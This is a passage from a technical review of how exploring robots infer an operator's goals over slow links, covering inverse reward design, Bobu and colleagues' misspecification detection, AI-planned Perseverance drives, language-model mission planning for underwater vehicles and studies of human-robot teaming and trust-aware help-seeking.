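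$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\;P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the written reward. $\tilde Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the exponential term over every reward Alice could have written.

On a reef with only coral and sand, the operator can write "prefer coral", which leads to eight views of coral and two of sand, or "prefer sand", which leads to the reverse. If $\beta$ is 0.5, an operator who wants coral would write "prefer coral" with probability $e^4/(e^4+e^1)$, or about 95%, and one who wants sand would write it about 5% of the time. If the robot starts by assigning equal probability to the two goals and then receives "prefer coral", it assigns about 95% probability to the operator wanting coral.

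The new site also has bacterial mat. Suppose a view of mat might be worth −1, 0 or +1 to the operator, and the robot initially gives each value a probability of one third. The old reef had no mat, so the operator was equally likely to write the same reward whichever value was correct, and the probabilities don't change. The robot has learned a lot about coral and sand, but it can detect from the unchanged probabilities that it has learned nothing about mat.

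### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. The average of −1, 0 and +1 is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward treats mat as neutral, just as if it had taken the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of possible true weights $w_i$ and choose the route with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{i}\; w_i^\top \phi(\xi)$$

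Ten views of mat now count as −10 and ten views of sand as 0, so the robot stays over the sand. In another version, which worked better in preliminary tests, the robot takes the worst case separately at each step. This version needs only one pessimistic sample for each kind of terrain, while the first needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every bad terrain at once.

"Worst" also needs a point of comparison. If the robot compares each route with staying where it is, it stays put when uncertainty is high, which is the waiting option. If it compares routes with the average features of the training map, it tries to repeat what it did there. The second comparison worked best in the researchers' tests, probably because most of each new map looked like the training map. They expect the best comparison to depend on the situation.

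The experiment used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new maps were 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. There were four versions:

- The robot could recognise lava, but the written reward had not taken it into account.
- Two sets of sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other.
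- The robot saw each square only as 50 noisy numbers, and its reward came from a model fitted directly to those numbers.
- The robot saw the same numbers, but a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target.

Inverse reward design with cautious planning led the robot into lava less often than following the written reward literally. The robot avoided lava reliably in the first two versions of the test and about as well in the third, where nobody had given it a concept of lava. The fourth was much harder for every method, because a classifier with no category for lava must assign it to another category, and eventually it labels a square of lava as the target.

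The fourth version is closest to the reef case, where classifiers and topic models process each picture before it reaches the reward model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method needs a reward close to the true one among its candidates, and that it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly. Mechergui and Sreedharan later tested a simplified version in their own grid worlds, and it was less successful.

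### Asking about rewards before departure

A written reward is mostly evidence about the best behaviour on the training map. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with software that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight, but the reward she writes mentions only price and stops. The software picks the right flight from the training list, so she thinks the reward is finished. On the next list, the software picks a cheap overnight flight.

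Their method asks Alice to choose between reward functions, including ones she would never have written. It might offer two that ignore stops, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the second shows that she dislikes overnight travel enough to pay more to avoid it. In another kind of query, she sets the weight of one or a few features while the rest stay fixed. The software picks the query whose answer should reveal the most about her true reward.

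The tests used lists of 100 flights and a ten-by-ten grid of hot and cold objects, with simulated answers. After as few as five answers, small queries chosen at random led to less regret in new environments than the original method. Queries chosen to be informative reduced regret substantially further and often recovered the true reward completely. These robots planned with the average of the remaining candidate rewards, so the improvement came from better knowledge of the goal rather than from caution.

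This is attractive for a robot with a slow modem because the questions concern the training environment. The operator can answer twenty of them on deck, leaving the modem free for pictures from the site. But Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method can't learn the weight of a feature missing from the training environment. The operator's answers would clarify the preference between coral and sand but give the robot no new information about mat.

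### When no hypothesis fits

Both methods assume that the true reward is among the candidates. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when it isn't. In one example, a robot arm carries a cup too close to a person, who pushes the arm away. None of the robot's candidate rewards includes distance from people. The push also moved the cup nearer the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table instead.

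Their robot first estimates how well its own concepts explain the push. Let $u_H$ be the push, and $u_H^*$ the gentlest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose the squared size of the push is 10. If the person pushed almost straight down and the gentlest equivalent is 9, then $\hat\beta$ is 3.5. If they pushed mostly sideways and a downward push of 1 would have lowered the cup just as much, $\hat\beta$ is about 0.4. Someone who wanted the cup lower would hardly have pushed so hard in the wrong direction, so they probably wanted something else.

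The robot turns this into a weight $q$ between 0 and 1 and scales its learning by it:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\, q\, \Delta\Phi$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the robot's current weights, which in this case express costs, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\Delta\Phi$ is the change in the known features. The robot learns fully from the push when $q$ is 1 and ignores it when $q$ is 0.

In the first experiment, 12 people each corrected a moving arm, and $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. Another 12 people taught an arm in four tasks. When they corrected a feature missing from the robot's model, the arm's path ended up closer to the ideal one than with ordinary learning. When the model included the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, though they did not rate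 the robot as better at completing the task. The samples are small, and ten of the 12 people in the second study had technical backgrounds. Still, the method was tested with real people and a real robot, unlike either version of inverse reward design in the experiments above.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to whole demonstrations and suggests that a robot with low confidence in every hypothesis can either stop and ask, or discard the input and carry on. A robot that is out of contact can't ask, and discarding the input is risky because the labels that fit worst may be the first sign that the operator's interests have changed. If a biologist who was counting fish starts marking pictures of dead coral as interesting, a reef robot would do better to keep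 its old reward model, save those pictures and similar ones, and ask about them at the next contact.

Detecting the change would also be harder with labels than with pushes. A push on the arm has seven components, so its direction alone can show that something is wrong, while a yes-or-no label has only one bit, and some hypothesis will nearly always fit it. The 2020 paper describes how a robot with many hypotheses can explain each input separately and mistake a missing concept for noise, until it has so many inputs that no hypothesis fits them all. A reef robot with 90 labels may surface before that happens.

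### Caution in a place where everything is new

A robot explorer is sent to find unfamiliar things, but one that plans for the worst case avoids them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. This matters little in Lavaland because lava covers only 5% of the map and the target is familiar.

On the invented reef, rubble covers 70% of the site and bacterial mat 5%, so three quarters of it would be unfamiliar to a robot prepared on coral and sand. If the robot can tell rubble from coral and stays on familiar ground, a fifth of which is coral, it takes 5,760 interesting pictures over the dive. That is three times the 1,920 taken by the robot that relied on its roughness score. But the cautious robot never photographs the mat, and because its results look good, nobody would have a reason to look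 for one.

One reply is that looking is much safer than touching. Lavaland has no action for looking at a square without entering it, but a reef robot can photograph a mat from two metres up and lose only a second if the picture is worthless. Observing from a distance also gives the operator something to judge at the next contact.

The robot could also reserve a tenth of the dive, or 2,880 pictures, for unfamiliar ground. If it spread these evenly over the rubble and the mat, about 192 would show the mat, and the robot would take 576 fewer pictures of coral. This is a loss if every interesting picture counts the same. Reserving the pictures is probably still worthwhile, because one picture of the mat sent to the ship could lead the operator to redirect the rest of the dive, and because the robot can stop photographing rubble once it has a few examples.

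The most promising answer is for the robot to be cautious only about acts that can't be undone. It would first rule out any route that might cause permanent harm under some plausible reward function, then choose the remaining route with the highest average value. It would treat a wasted photograph as a small loss but a broken coral as unacceptable. In the table of options, likewise, the loss from the reversible action stayed small however bad the mistake was.

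What the robot should do depends on knowing which acts are reversible, which is hard to judge in unfamiliar places. Driving forward is normally easy to undo, but not in soft sand like the patch that trapped the Mars rover Spirit. An underwater robot hovering over a new kind of sponge may be smothering it with sediment stirred up by its thrusters, and an operator who has never seen the sponge could not have listed that as a forbidden act.

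## Can a general-purpose AI model stand in for the operator?

A general-purpose AI model might fill in what the operator left out, or even answer the robot's queries while the operator is out of reach. Large language models learn from huge collections of text, and vision-language models learn from images as well, so both can respond to text on almost any subject. For example, a model whose training included a lot of marine biology might supply a rule against stirring up sediment over a sponge, even if the operator never thought of it.

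A general-purpose model can stand in for the operator in three ways. It can turn the operator's words into a plan, draft a plan on Earth or on the ship for people to check before they send it, or travel with the robot and judge what the operator would find interesting. Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others. A model that handles "inspect the pipeline" perfectly may still be bad at picking the reef photographs a biologist would keep, and if it picks them on the sea floor, nobody can correct its choices until the next contact.

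### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres, following waypoints that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had chosen on Earth. JPL gave Claude the orbital images and slope data that human planners use. Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first had to give Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

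The engineers ran those commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables for problems such as hazards along the route. They also reviewed the plans themselves and made minor changes. In one place, ground-level pictures that Claude had not received showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split the route more precisely than Claude had.

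JPL says the route was created "without the input of human route planners", which is a little too strong. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that drivers planned the start of the 10 December route from the rover's own pictures. The rover's self-driving software could choose its own path only inside marked "keep-in zones".

The two drives are good evidence that a general-purpose model can plan a route that experts barely need to change. They are too few to give a useful error rate, because a process that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. Human review was also part of the process, so the drives don't show how often the model would fail on its own. The engineers' estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time is a forecast. JPL called the drives a demonstration, and there seems to be no public report of another AI-planned drive in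 2026.

Claude had to find a safe route through a field of rocks, but it didn't have to decide which rocks were worth visiting. Engineers can test a route in simulation, but they have no simulator that shows whether a biologist would want a picture of a bacterial mat. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, expects AI tools to search large volumes of rover images and flag interesting features for the science team. A model doing that would come closer to judging what is interesting, but scientists would review what it flagged.

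### From a chat window to a mission plan

Engineers were building ordinary-language interfaces for operators of underwater vehicles before large language models were common. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of a chat program called MIRIAM in a Scottish sea loch. An underwater vehicle surveyed the bottom and sent messages by acoustic modem, at up to 13.9 kilobits per second, to a small robot boat. The boat relayed them by Wi-Fi to a control room on shore, where an operator could type questions about the vehicle and its progress.

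The operator gave commands, such as starting or aborting the mission, through separate software, not through the chat. Changing a goal mid-mission by voice or keyboard was planned for later. The trials took six days over about six weeks and exposed faults that simulation had hidden. The simulator had treated vehicles as always connected by Wi-Fi, so MIRIAM's code for finding them couldn't handle a vehicle that connected intermittently over an acoustic link. Differences in message format also affected the vehicle's reported position. Robb and colleagues call the trials a success but give no error rate for the answers.

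Eight years later, researchers at the same university had language models plan the mission. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) connected three open models to a database of what each vehicle can do and what each kind of mission requires. They asked for a 3D map of a structure and a test of its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion. One version of the simulated vehicle could make the map but had no arm to test the anodes, so the correct answer was that it could do only part of the mission.

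When the researchers withheld the mission's requirements, Llama 3 and GPT-OSS each answered correctly in two of five runs, and Qwen2.5 never did. The models tended to declare the whole mission possible, and even their correct answers misidentified the missing part. When given the requirements, GPT-OSS answered correctly in every run, Llama 3 in four and Qwen2.5 in one.

GPT-OSS then wrote five plans for a simple inspection, all of them workable. For the mission that included anode testing, two of its five plans would have worked, but none of the ten plans from the other two models would have. In a simulated inspection without faults, GPT-OSS made the four necessary calls to the vehicle's software and needed no correction, while Qwen2.5 averaged 7.4 calls and 3.4 human corrections.

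Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and the best current models would very likely do better. But Ellis and colleagues ran these models on a laptop, and a vehicle out of contact can use only a model it can run onboard. Their safeguard, which lets the operator approve or edit each action before the vehicle takes it, would suit a slow link quite well because a line of text needs far less bandwidth than a picture.

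Other models turn instructions directly into movement. *NereidVLA* (2026) takes four pictures from the last 1.5 seconds and an instruction, and predicts where the robot should be at ten moments over the next five seconds. In *USIM and U0* (2025), a model of this type succeeded in 87.5% of its simulated navigation trials. *UnderwaterVLA* (2025) reports a test on a real robot, which told letters apart in 51 of 60 attempts and reached a named object in four of five. These figures measure how well a robot follows an instruction, which someone still has to choose.

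In their review *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024, revised November 2026), Abdullah, Blow and colleagues still consider missions run by natural-language instructions to be at the research stage. Before practical use, they want more reliable sensing and communication, wider field tests, certification, and safe ways to pass authority between person and machine.

### A sentence as a reward function

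A sentence can also set the scores that a planner uses. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language model a description of ground that a rover can cross. The model scores each pixel of a camera image by how well it matches the description. The software projects the scores onto the ground, allows for the rover's size and shape, and treats the result as a map of speeds. A planner then looks for the fastest route.

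Suppose the sentence is "firm, flat ground", bedrock scores 0.9 and loose sand 0.2, and the planner treats these scores as speeds in metres per second. Crossing ten metres of sand would take 50 seconds, so the rover would take any detour over bedrock shorter than 45 metres. The operator has set this trade-off without labelling any pictures.

Ku and colleagues tested the method on a real rover indoors and off-road, on simulated Mars and Moon rovers over 200 generated terrains, and on real planetary images. The method assumes that similar-looking ground behaves similarly, an assumption that misled Perseverance's team on the slope out of Jezero Crater.

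Sentences also take little data to send. Welsh, Putane and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision–Language Models via Prompting*, studied cameras that inspect other spacecraft. A conventional detector recognizes a fixed list of parts, and adding a part after launch means retraining the detector and uploading new weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the model they studied, operators can add a part by sending its name, without changing the weights. The model fits within the memory and computing power of current embedded processors, and was more useful for large structures than for small components.

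The reef robot's modem carries 1,000 bits per second, so a 100-character sentence takes 0.8 seconds to send. A new model with seven billion 16-bit weights would take about three and a half years.

### Judging pictures on board

Jin, Lessa and colleagues (2026), in *DINO-Explorer*, come closer to on-board judgment, with software that decides which moments of a dive deserve a person's attention. A vision model called DINOv3 turns each video frame into a list of numbers $z_t$, and a small network predicts that list from the previous 50. The surprise at time $t$ is

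$$S_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert^2 + 0.5\,\big(1 - \text{sim}(z_t, \hat z_t)\big),$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the prediction and "sim" measures whether the two lists point in the same direction. A fish that suddenly changes course raises $S_t$. So does a turn by the robot, so the network also receives an estimate of the camera's own motion, which removed 45.5% of the false alarms.

The researchers replayed underwater footage from oyster restoration surveys in the North Sea. At the chosen setting, the software kept 78.8% of the events that human reviewers agreed on, and reviewers confirmed 56.8% of its alerts. If the reef robot did as well, reviewers would confirm about 51 of its 90 photographs, which makes the software a useful filter.

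But surprise is the same kind of signal that led the curious robot Aqua to follow divers, and it gives the operator no way to say what they want. The software can also miss small things because it averages 1,024 patches of each frame into one description, partly to keep drifting particles from triggering it. A crab that fills ten patches makes up less than 1% of that average.

In *CoralPlan* (Gao, Zhao and Cai, 2026), a vision-language model receives a picture of a coral and an operator's instruction, such as "take a close look at the lesion". It then chooses whether the robot should circle the coral, hover close to it or survey along a line. In 36 trials with a real robot in a clear pool, the model chose the requested motion 28 times. The robot also completed the chosen motion 28 times, but both steps succeeded in only 23 trials (63.9%).

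In five trials the robot chose the wrong thing to do but did it well, and in another five it chose correctly but didn't get the views it needed. Xu and colleagues warn that a single reward score mixes up these two kinds of failure, so it can't show which part of the system needs repair. The pool was also an easy setting, because the four printed corals had appeared in the training pictures and an external system tracked positions.

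Gao and colleagues tested the model's choices separately on stored pictures, this time with a view from above as a fourth option:

| Information used | Correct choices, synthetic test set | Correct choices, 87 real reef photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None (always choose the commonest option) | 31.1% | 85.1% |
| Picture only | 42.8% | 24.1% |
| Instruction only | 64.8% | 50.6% |
| Instruction with the wrong picture | 67.3% | 51.3% |
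| Instruction with the right picture | 74.4% | 56.3% |

On the real reef photographs, the model did far worse than a rule that ignores both the picture and the operator. The comparison favors that rule because one option was correct for most of those photographs, and the model beat it on a broader score covering all four parts of its plan. Still, replacing the right picture with a wrong one lowered the model's score by only five percentage points. Most of its skill came from the instruction, which suggests that it would be a weak judge of a scene nobody had described. Wang and colleagues ask for an explicit objective and a meaningful baseline before accepting that a machine has made a scientific decision, and this table illustrates why the baseline matters.

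Vision-language models have also guided whole surveys. Wu, Modi and colleagues (2025) report in *DREAM* that their system covered 8.88% more oysters than a plain vision-language model, in 23% fewer steps. In their shipwreck scenes, it covered the whole wreck without collisions, while the plain model covered about 60% on average. *CORAL* (2026), however, reports that DREAM collided frequently, and attributes this to consulting a slow model at every step. In *CORAL*, the model picks waypoints and a separate planner handles the movement. Both systems had to find things that the designers had named, so the results don't show whether a model would notice something valuable that nobody had mentioned.

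General-purpose models are also weak on marine knowledge. *MarineEval* (2025) tested 17 vision-language models on 2,000 questions about marine images. The models struggled, and often invented answers when asked to identify a species or locate something in the picture. In *FishNet++*, Khan, Radwan and colleagues (2025) found that the best open models identified fewer than 10% of fish species correctly. The leading models have improved a lot since then, so these results probably understate what a leading model could do on Earth or on a well-connected ship. They are a better guide to the small models that fit on a robot.

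It is at least possible to run a large model in space. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes a model that ran on a computer in orbit and matched its results on the ground. A power fault had disabled the camera, so the team used uploaded test images. The test showed that the hardware and software worked, but it involved no new observations.

A model on the robot could also decide when to ask for help. *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes that a satellite answer a question on board when its model is confident, and otherwise send the raw image to the ground. This would also save bandwidth on the reef, provided the model is usually right when it is confident. Ellis and colleagues' models were confident about a vehicle with no arm. A robot with the same fault would not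 send the operator the images it had misread, which are the ones the operator most needs to see.

### What a sentence can leave out

Part of the evidence for using an on-board general-purpose model comes from robotics experiments. In new settings, two methods built on broadly trained models, Robometer and GIFT, did better than the methods they were compared with. None of these experiments measured how often an on-board model agrees with a particular operator about what is interesting on a real dive.

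There is also a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Marklund and colleagues' limit, by which a robot can't learn more about the operator's objective than the operator's message contains, assumes that the message is the only source. A general-purpose model brings a second one. If $W$ stands for the model's weights and $M$ for a message of $k$ bits, the limit becomes

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\le\; I(r^*; W) + I(r^*; M \mid W) \;\le\; I(r^*; W) + k.$$

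The first term on the right is what the model's training already reveals about the operator's objective $r^*$. The sentence "photograph any coral that looks diseased or recently dead" has 57 characters, or 456 bits, and crosses the modem in under half a second. If the training included many examples of diseased coral, the model can use this short message to retrieve a description of disease that the operator could never have written as a formula. If the operator sent ninety yes-or-no labels instead, the robot would have to infer from them that the operator was interested in disease.

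The extra term is small when the training doesn't cover the scene. A sponge that no biologist has photographed is missing from the internet as well as from last year's reef, and the model may describe it as the nearest familiar thing. Chen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with well-known corals. Off-the-shelf models for outlining objects often failed to detect the species they wanted, particularly small ones on cluttered parts of the reef. That is one reason their operator clicks on patches of a real picture. The operator can click on a coral without knowing its name but has to have seen one first, whereas a sentence can describe something that nobody on the ship has found yet.

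Better training wouldn't remove the other problem, which is that operators who give the same instructions can want different things. Suppose two biologists each ask a robot to count fish, and both robots come across a band of freshly dead coral. One biologist would want the robot to stop counting and trace the band. The other would want it to carry on, because this year's count needs to be comparable with last year's. A model could write a persuasive case for either choice, but nothing on the reef or in the instructions shows which one each biologist would prefer. If the model picks the more common preference, it will be wrong about one of them.

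The operator can settle some of this on deck by delegating a limited decision, such as "If you find something that looks like a die-off, spend up to 20 minutes on it, then resume the count." The model still has to recognise a die-off, but a mistake takes at most 20 minutes from the fish count, a risk the operator has already accepted. It's much harder to justify letting a model rewrite the goal for the rest of the dive or approve an action the robot can't undo.

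A model on board could answer the robot's queries and label all 28,800 pictures without using the modem, but this is riskier than it looks. A tired biologist who mislabels one picture in twenty makes scattered errors that largely average out, whereas a model that mistakes bacterial mat for bare sand makes the same error every time. On the invented reef, where mat covers 5% of the site, an even survey would give the reward model 1,440 labels that are all wrong in the same way, and more data would only increase its confidence in the error.

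The operator can catch an error like that over the link if the robot marks the model's labels as guesses and sends one picture of each kind of seabed, including the kinds the model labels as dull. With 15 kinds, that takes a sixth of the 90 photographs. If the robot's map separates mat from sand, one of the 15 pictures shows the mat, and the operator's answer about that picture should override all 1,440 guesses.

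## When does an operator's involvement improve the mission?

An operator who corrects a model's guesses about bacterial mat improves the mission only if they look at the picture, judge it correctly and answer in time. Operators can help a robot pursue the goal it already has, for example by steering it out of a crevice, or they can change the goal, as when a biologist tells a robot that has been counting fish to trace a band of dead coral. Researchers have measured the effects of the first kind of help much more than the second.

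### Search and rescue with and without an operator

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. They adapted the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence agency's competition in which robot teams searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. A team scored one point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres. The objects included ropes, helmets, drills and mannequins representing survivors.

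They first analysed recordings of four one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland. The operators steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, 3.6% of the time, usually to send them to new areas, so it seemed possible that the robots could manage alone.

Robinson and colleagues then ran twelve 30-minute missions at a test site in Brisbane. Two operators, who had each done about 100 earlier runs, used three or four robots to search three courses with 16 objects each. On each course, each operator first did a mission with full control of the robots, then one in which the robots chose their own movements. Safety staff followed the robots and could stop them.

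In the second kind of mission, only movement was autonomous. The detection software raised many false alarms, so the operator still checked each detection before submitting it.

| Pair of missions | Objects found with an operator in control | Objects found with robots choosing their movements |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
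| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which probably includes two objects that the operator confirmed after time ran out.

Seven of the 11 points separating the totals come from one pair of missions. In that pair, an added obstacle had left a narrow gap, and the robots on their own made little progress beyond it. The operator thought brief joystick control or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. The other five pairs totaled 76 points with the operator and 72 without, and three of them were tied. So on these courses the operator usually helped little, but helped a great deal when the robots got stuck.

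Robots with an operator also covered 11% more ground, travelled 14% further and found their first object after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds for robots on their own. There were two safety incidents with an operator and three without, which is too few to compare. In the last pair of missions, both found every object, but the robots on their own detected the sixteenth object almost four minutes sooner.

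With two operators and six pairs, these averages are rough. The order of the missions may also have made the autonomous ones look better, because by the second mission the operator had already seen many of the objects on that course, which would have made them easier to confirm.

### What the operators did, and what they couldn't see

When operators had control, they used the joystick for only about two minutes per mission. The robots spent 70% of the time in "directed autonomy", finding their own way while the operator assigned tasks or prioritized areas. Operators also sent second robots into risky places as backup, and in at least one case worked out an object's correct position after the software got it wrong.

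In all of these cases, the operator helped with execution. Marking an area as a priority comes closest to setting a goal, but the area mattered only because it might contain objects on DARPA's list.

Operators often couldn't tell what the robots were trying to do. One wrongly expected the robots' chosen paths to leave them too little time to cover the course. Another saw robots linger in areas that looked fully explored, which happened because the software treated large open spaces outdoors as unexplored. One operator said that if a motor failed, "I don't really have a way of knowing" until they checked that robot and saw it hadn't moved.

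Robinson and colleagues think this lack of information may have led operators to intervene unnecessarily. In an earlier cave run, operators who lacked confidence in the robots took over and rolled some of them, breaking hardware. After watching the autonomous missions, both operators trusted the robots more and expected to intervene less.

A short message could help here even on a slow link. The message "leaving the reef edge to check for more sponges" takes about as much data as two telemetry packets, and the operator no longer has to guess the robot's intention from its track.

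### Asking for help when trust is low

A robot can also consider how much the operator trusts it when deciding whether to ask for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) tested this with a simulated robot that collects objects from shelves while a person watches. For each object, the robot either tries alone or asks the person to collect it by joystick. If the robot tries alone, the person can let it continue or take over.

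The robot and the person together earn 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, 1 if it asks for help, and none if the person takes over unasked. They lose 4 points if the robot fails. The robot succeeds with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which have obstacles in front of them.

In the first experiment, 39 students each did 71 trials. The researchers used data from 33 of them to fit a POMDP whose hidden state is whether the person's trust is high or low. With hard objects, people let the robot continue 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low.

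These numbers almost settle when the robot should ask. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. If $b$ is the probability that trust is high, the attempt is worth more than the single point for asking when

$$1.25\,(0.43 + 0.51\,b) > 1,$$

which means $b$ above about 0.73. The researchers' full calculation, which includes effects on later trials, gave the same threshold. Their robot never asks about easy objects, and asks about hard ones only when $b$ is at or below the threshold.

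In the second experiment, 20 new participants worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust, for 40 trials each in random order. Among the 18 whose data the researchers kept, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007).

The baseline robot never asked for help, so part of the gain may come simply from asking. By the researchers' estimates, a robot that always asked about hard objects would have scored about 76.

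The rule also depends on the penalty for failure being small. When the person trusts it, the robot attempts hard objects without asking, even though it fails a quarter of the time. If the penalty were more than 5 points instead of 4, a simple calculation for one trial would favour asking about every hard object, however much the person trusted the robot. Breaking a coral would surely warrant a penalty of more than 5 points.

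On a slow link, the operator can't take over in time, so this robot's questions would lose their main benefit, which is avoiding interruptions. The robot would need a different reason to ask, such as the value of the answer.

### Getting help to a robot that is out of range

In the shelf experiment, the person was always available. In *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a fleet of robots has to arrange its own contact with the operator. In the simulations, a robot can exchange data with another robot or the operator only when they are within five metres and in clear view of each other.

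While exploring, the robots meet in pairs to combine their maps and agree on the next meeting. At least one robot is supposed to return to the operator every 60 seconds. If it brings a request for help, the software assigns some robots to form a chain between the operator and the robot that needs help. The chain carries live video to the operator and steering commands back to the robot, while any remaining robots continue exploring. The operator can walk along the chain so that it needs fewer robots.

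The researchers compared this with four alternatives, using eight simulated robots. In the cave they simulated, which measured 65 by 57 metres, the robots came across five tasks that needed help:

| Arrangement | Requests completed | Whole mission | Average time from finding a task to finishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyKites | 100% | 1,571 s | 304 s |
| Requests wait until exploration ends | 100% | 1,647 s | 894 s |
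| Operator walks to each robot, with no chain | 100% | 3,105 s | 424 s |
| Robots can't go directly from one request to the next | 100% | 2,792 s | 426 s |
| Operator stays in one place | 60% | not finished | not finished |

Leaving every request until the end made the mission only 5% longer but nearly tripled the average wait. The longer wait may not matter much if the request is about a closed door. But if the operator's answer would have changed what the robots were looking for, they would have explored for almost ten more minutes with the old goal, and the total mission time would hardly show it.

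Zhang and colleagues also tried the system with three real robots in a 35 by 20 metre office. The operator used the chain to inspect a room and push open a door, and both requests were complete after 523 seconds. The test shows that the method can work on real robots, but it had no baseline. The requests were again mostly about execution.

### Scientists who change their plans

Field scientists regularly help set robots' goals. *Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* (2023), for example, describes a field competition in which people identified and ranked targets before sending legged robots to measure them. *Testing Mars-inspired operational strategies for semi-autonomous rovers on the Moon* reports that scientists on a real mission, the Mars Exploration Rovers, also changed their procedures after landing in response to unexpected circumstances.

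Wilson, Nachon and colleagues (2026), in *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)*, observed such changes at White Sands, a dune field in New Mexico, where they used a robotic leg to measure the strength of the ground. Three geoscientists each tested the hypothesis that the ground gets stronger from the sheltered face of one dune across the flat area to the next dune. Each chose the first locations to measure, and then an algorithm suggested the next ones.

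The algorithm scored locations for two objectives: exploration, which favours places with little data, and verification, which favours places where the measurements seem to disagree with the hypothesis. The geoscientists accepted a suggestion in six of nine rounds, but never the one that scored highest on either objective. They chose places that served both objectives, and changed the balance between them as data came in.

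A weighted score shows how this can happen. Let $E$ be a location's exploration score and $V$ its verification score, and suppose the scientist wants the location with the highest

$$wE + (1-w)V.$$

Location A has $E = 0.9$ and $V = 0.1$, B has 0.7 for both, and C has $E = 0.1$ and $V = 0.9$. A robot that only explores chooses A, and one that only verifies chooses C. A scientist who weights the two equally chooses B, which scores 0.7 against 0.5 for the others. If $w$, the weight on $E$, later falls to 0.1, the scientist chooses C, but a robot that left with $w$ fixed at 0.5 would still choose B.

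At Mount Hood in Oregon, the team's algorithm used the wrong criterion for which measurements were informative. It had learned from smooth landscapes, where a measurement is about equally useful anywhere along the line. The geoscientist at Mount Hood was studying patches of ice and wanted most of the measurements near their edges. The mismatch became apparent because the robot explained its suggestions.

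Wilson and colleagues point out that a scientist can accept a location while rejecting the robot's reason for choosing it. A robot that learned only from the acceptance would wrongly conclude that the scientist agreed with its reason. A yes-or-no label from the reef has the same weakness, because it doesn't include the operator's reason.

The study involved very few scientists and didn't measure whether their changes of plan led to better science, but it shows that experts with a clear hypothesis still adjust what they want from the next measurement. Sometimes they have to give up the hypothesis as well. *Intelligent prospector v2.0* (Mern, Corso and colleagues, 2024) warns that in mineral exploration, new data will often prove every stated hypothesis wrong. The paper's planner tries to detect this early, which would be a good moment for a robot to contact its operator about the goal.

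### When the insight comes too late

A scientist can revise the plan only while the robot can still act on it. Wilson and colleagues note that Mars scientists may understand the importance of a site only after the rover has driven away. The rover can sometimes go back, but this takes extra driving time. At Mount Hood, however, a patch of frozen ground visibly shrank within a few hours, so a robot sent back in the afternoon would have measured something different. Xu and colleagues likewise caution that field teams can't assume they can measure missed locations later.

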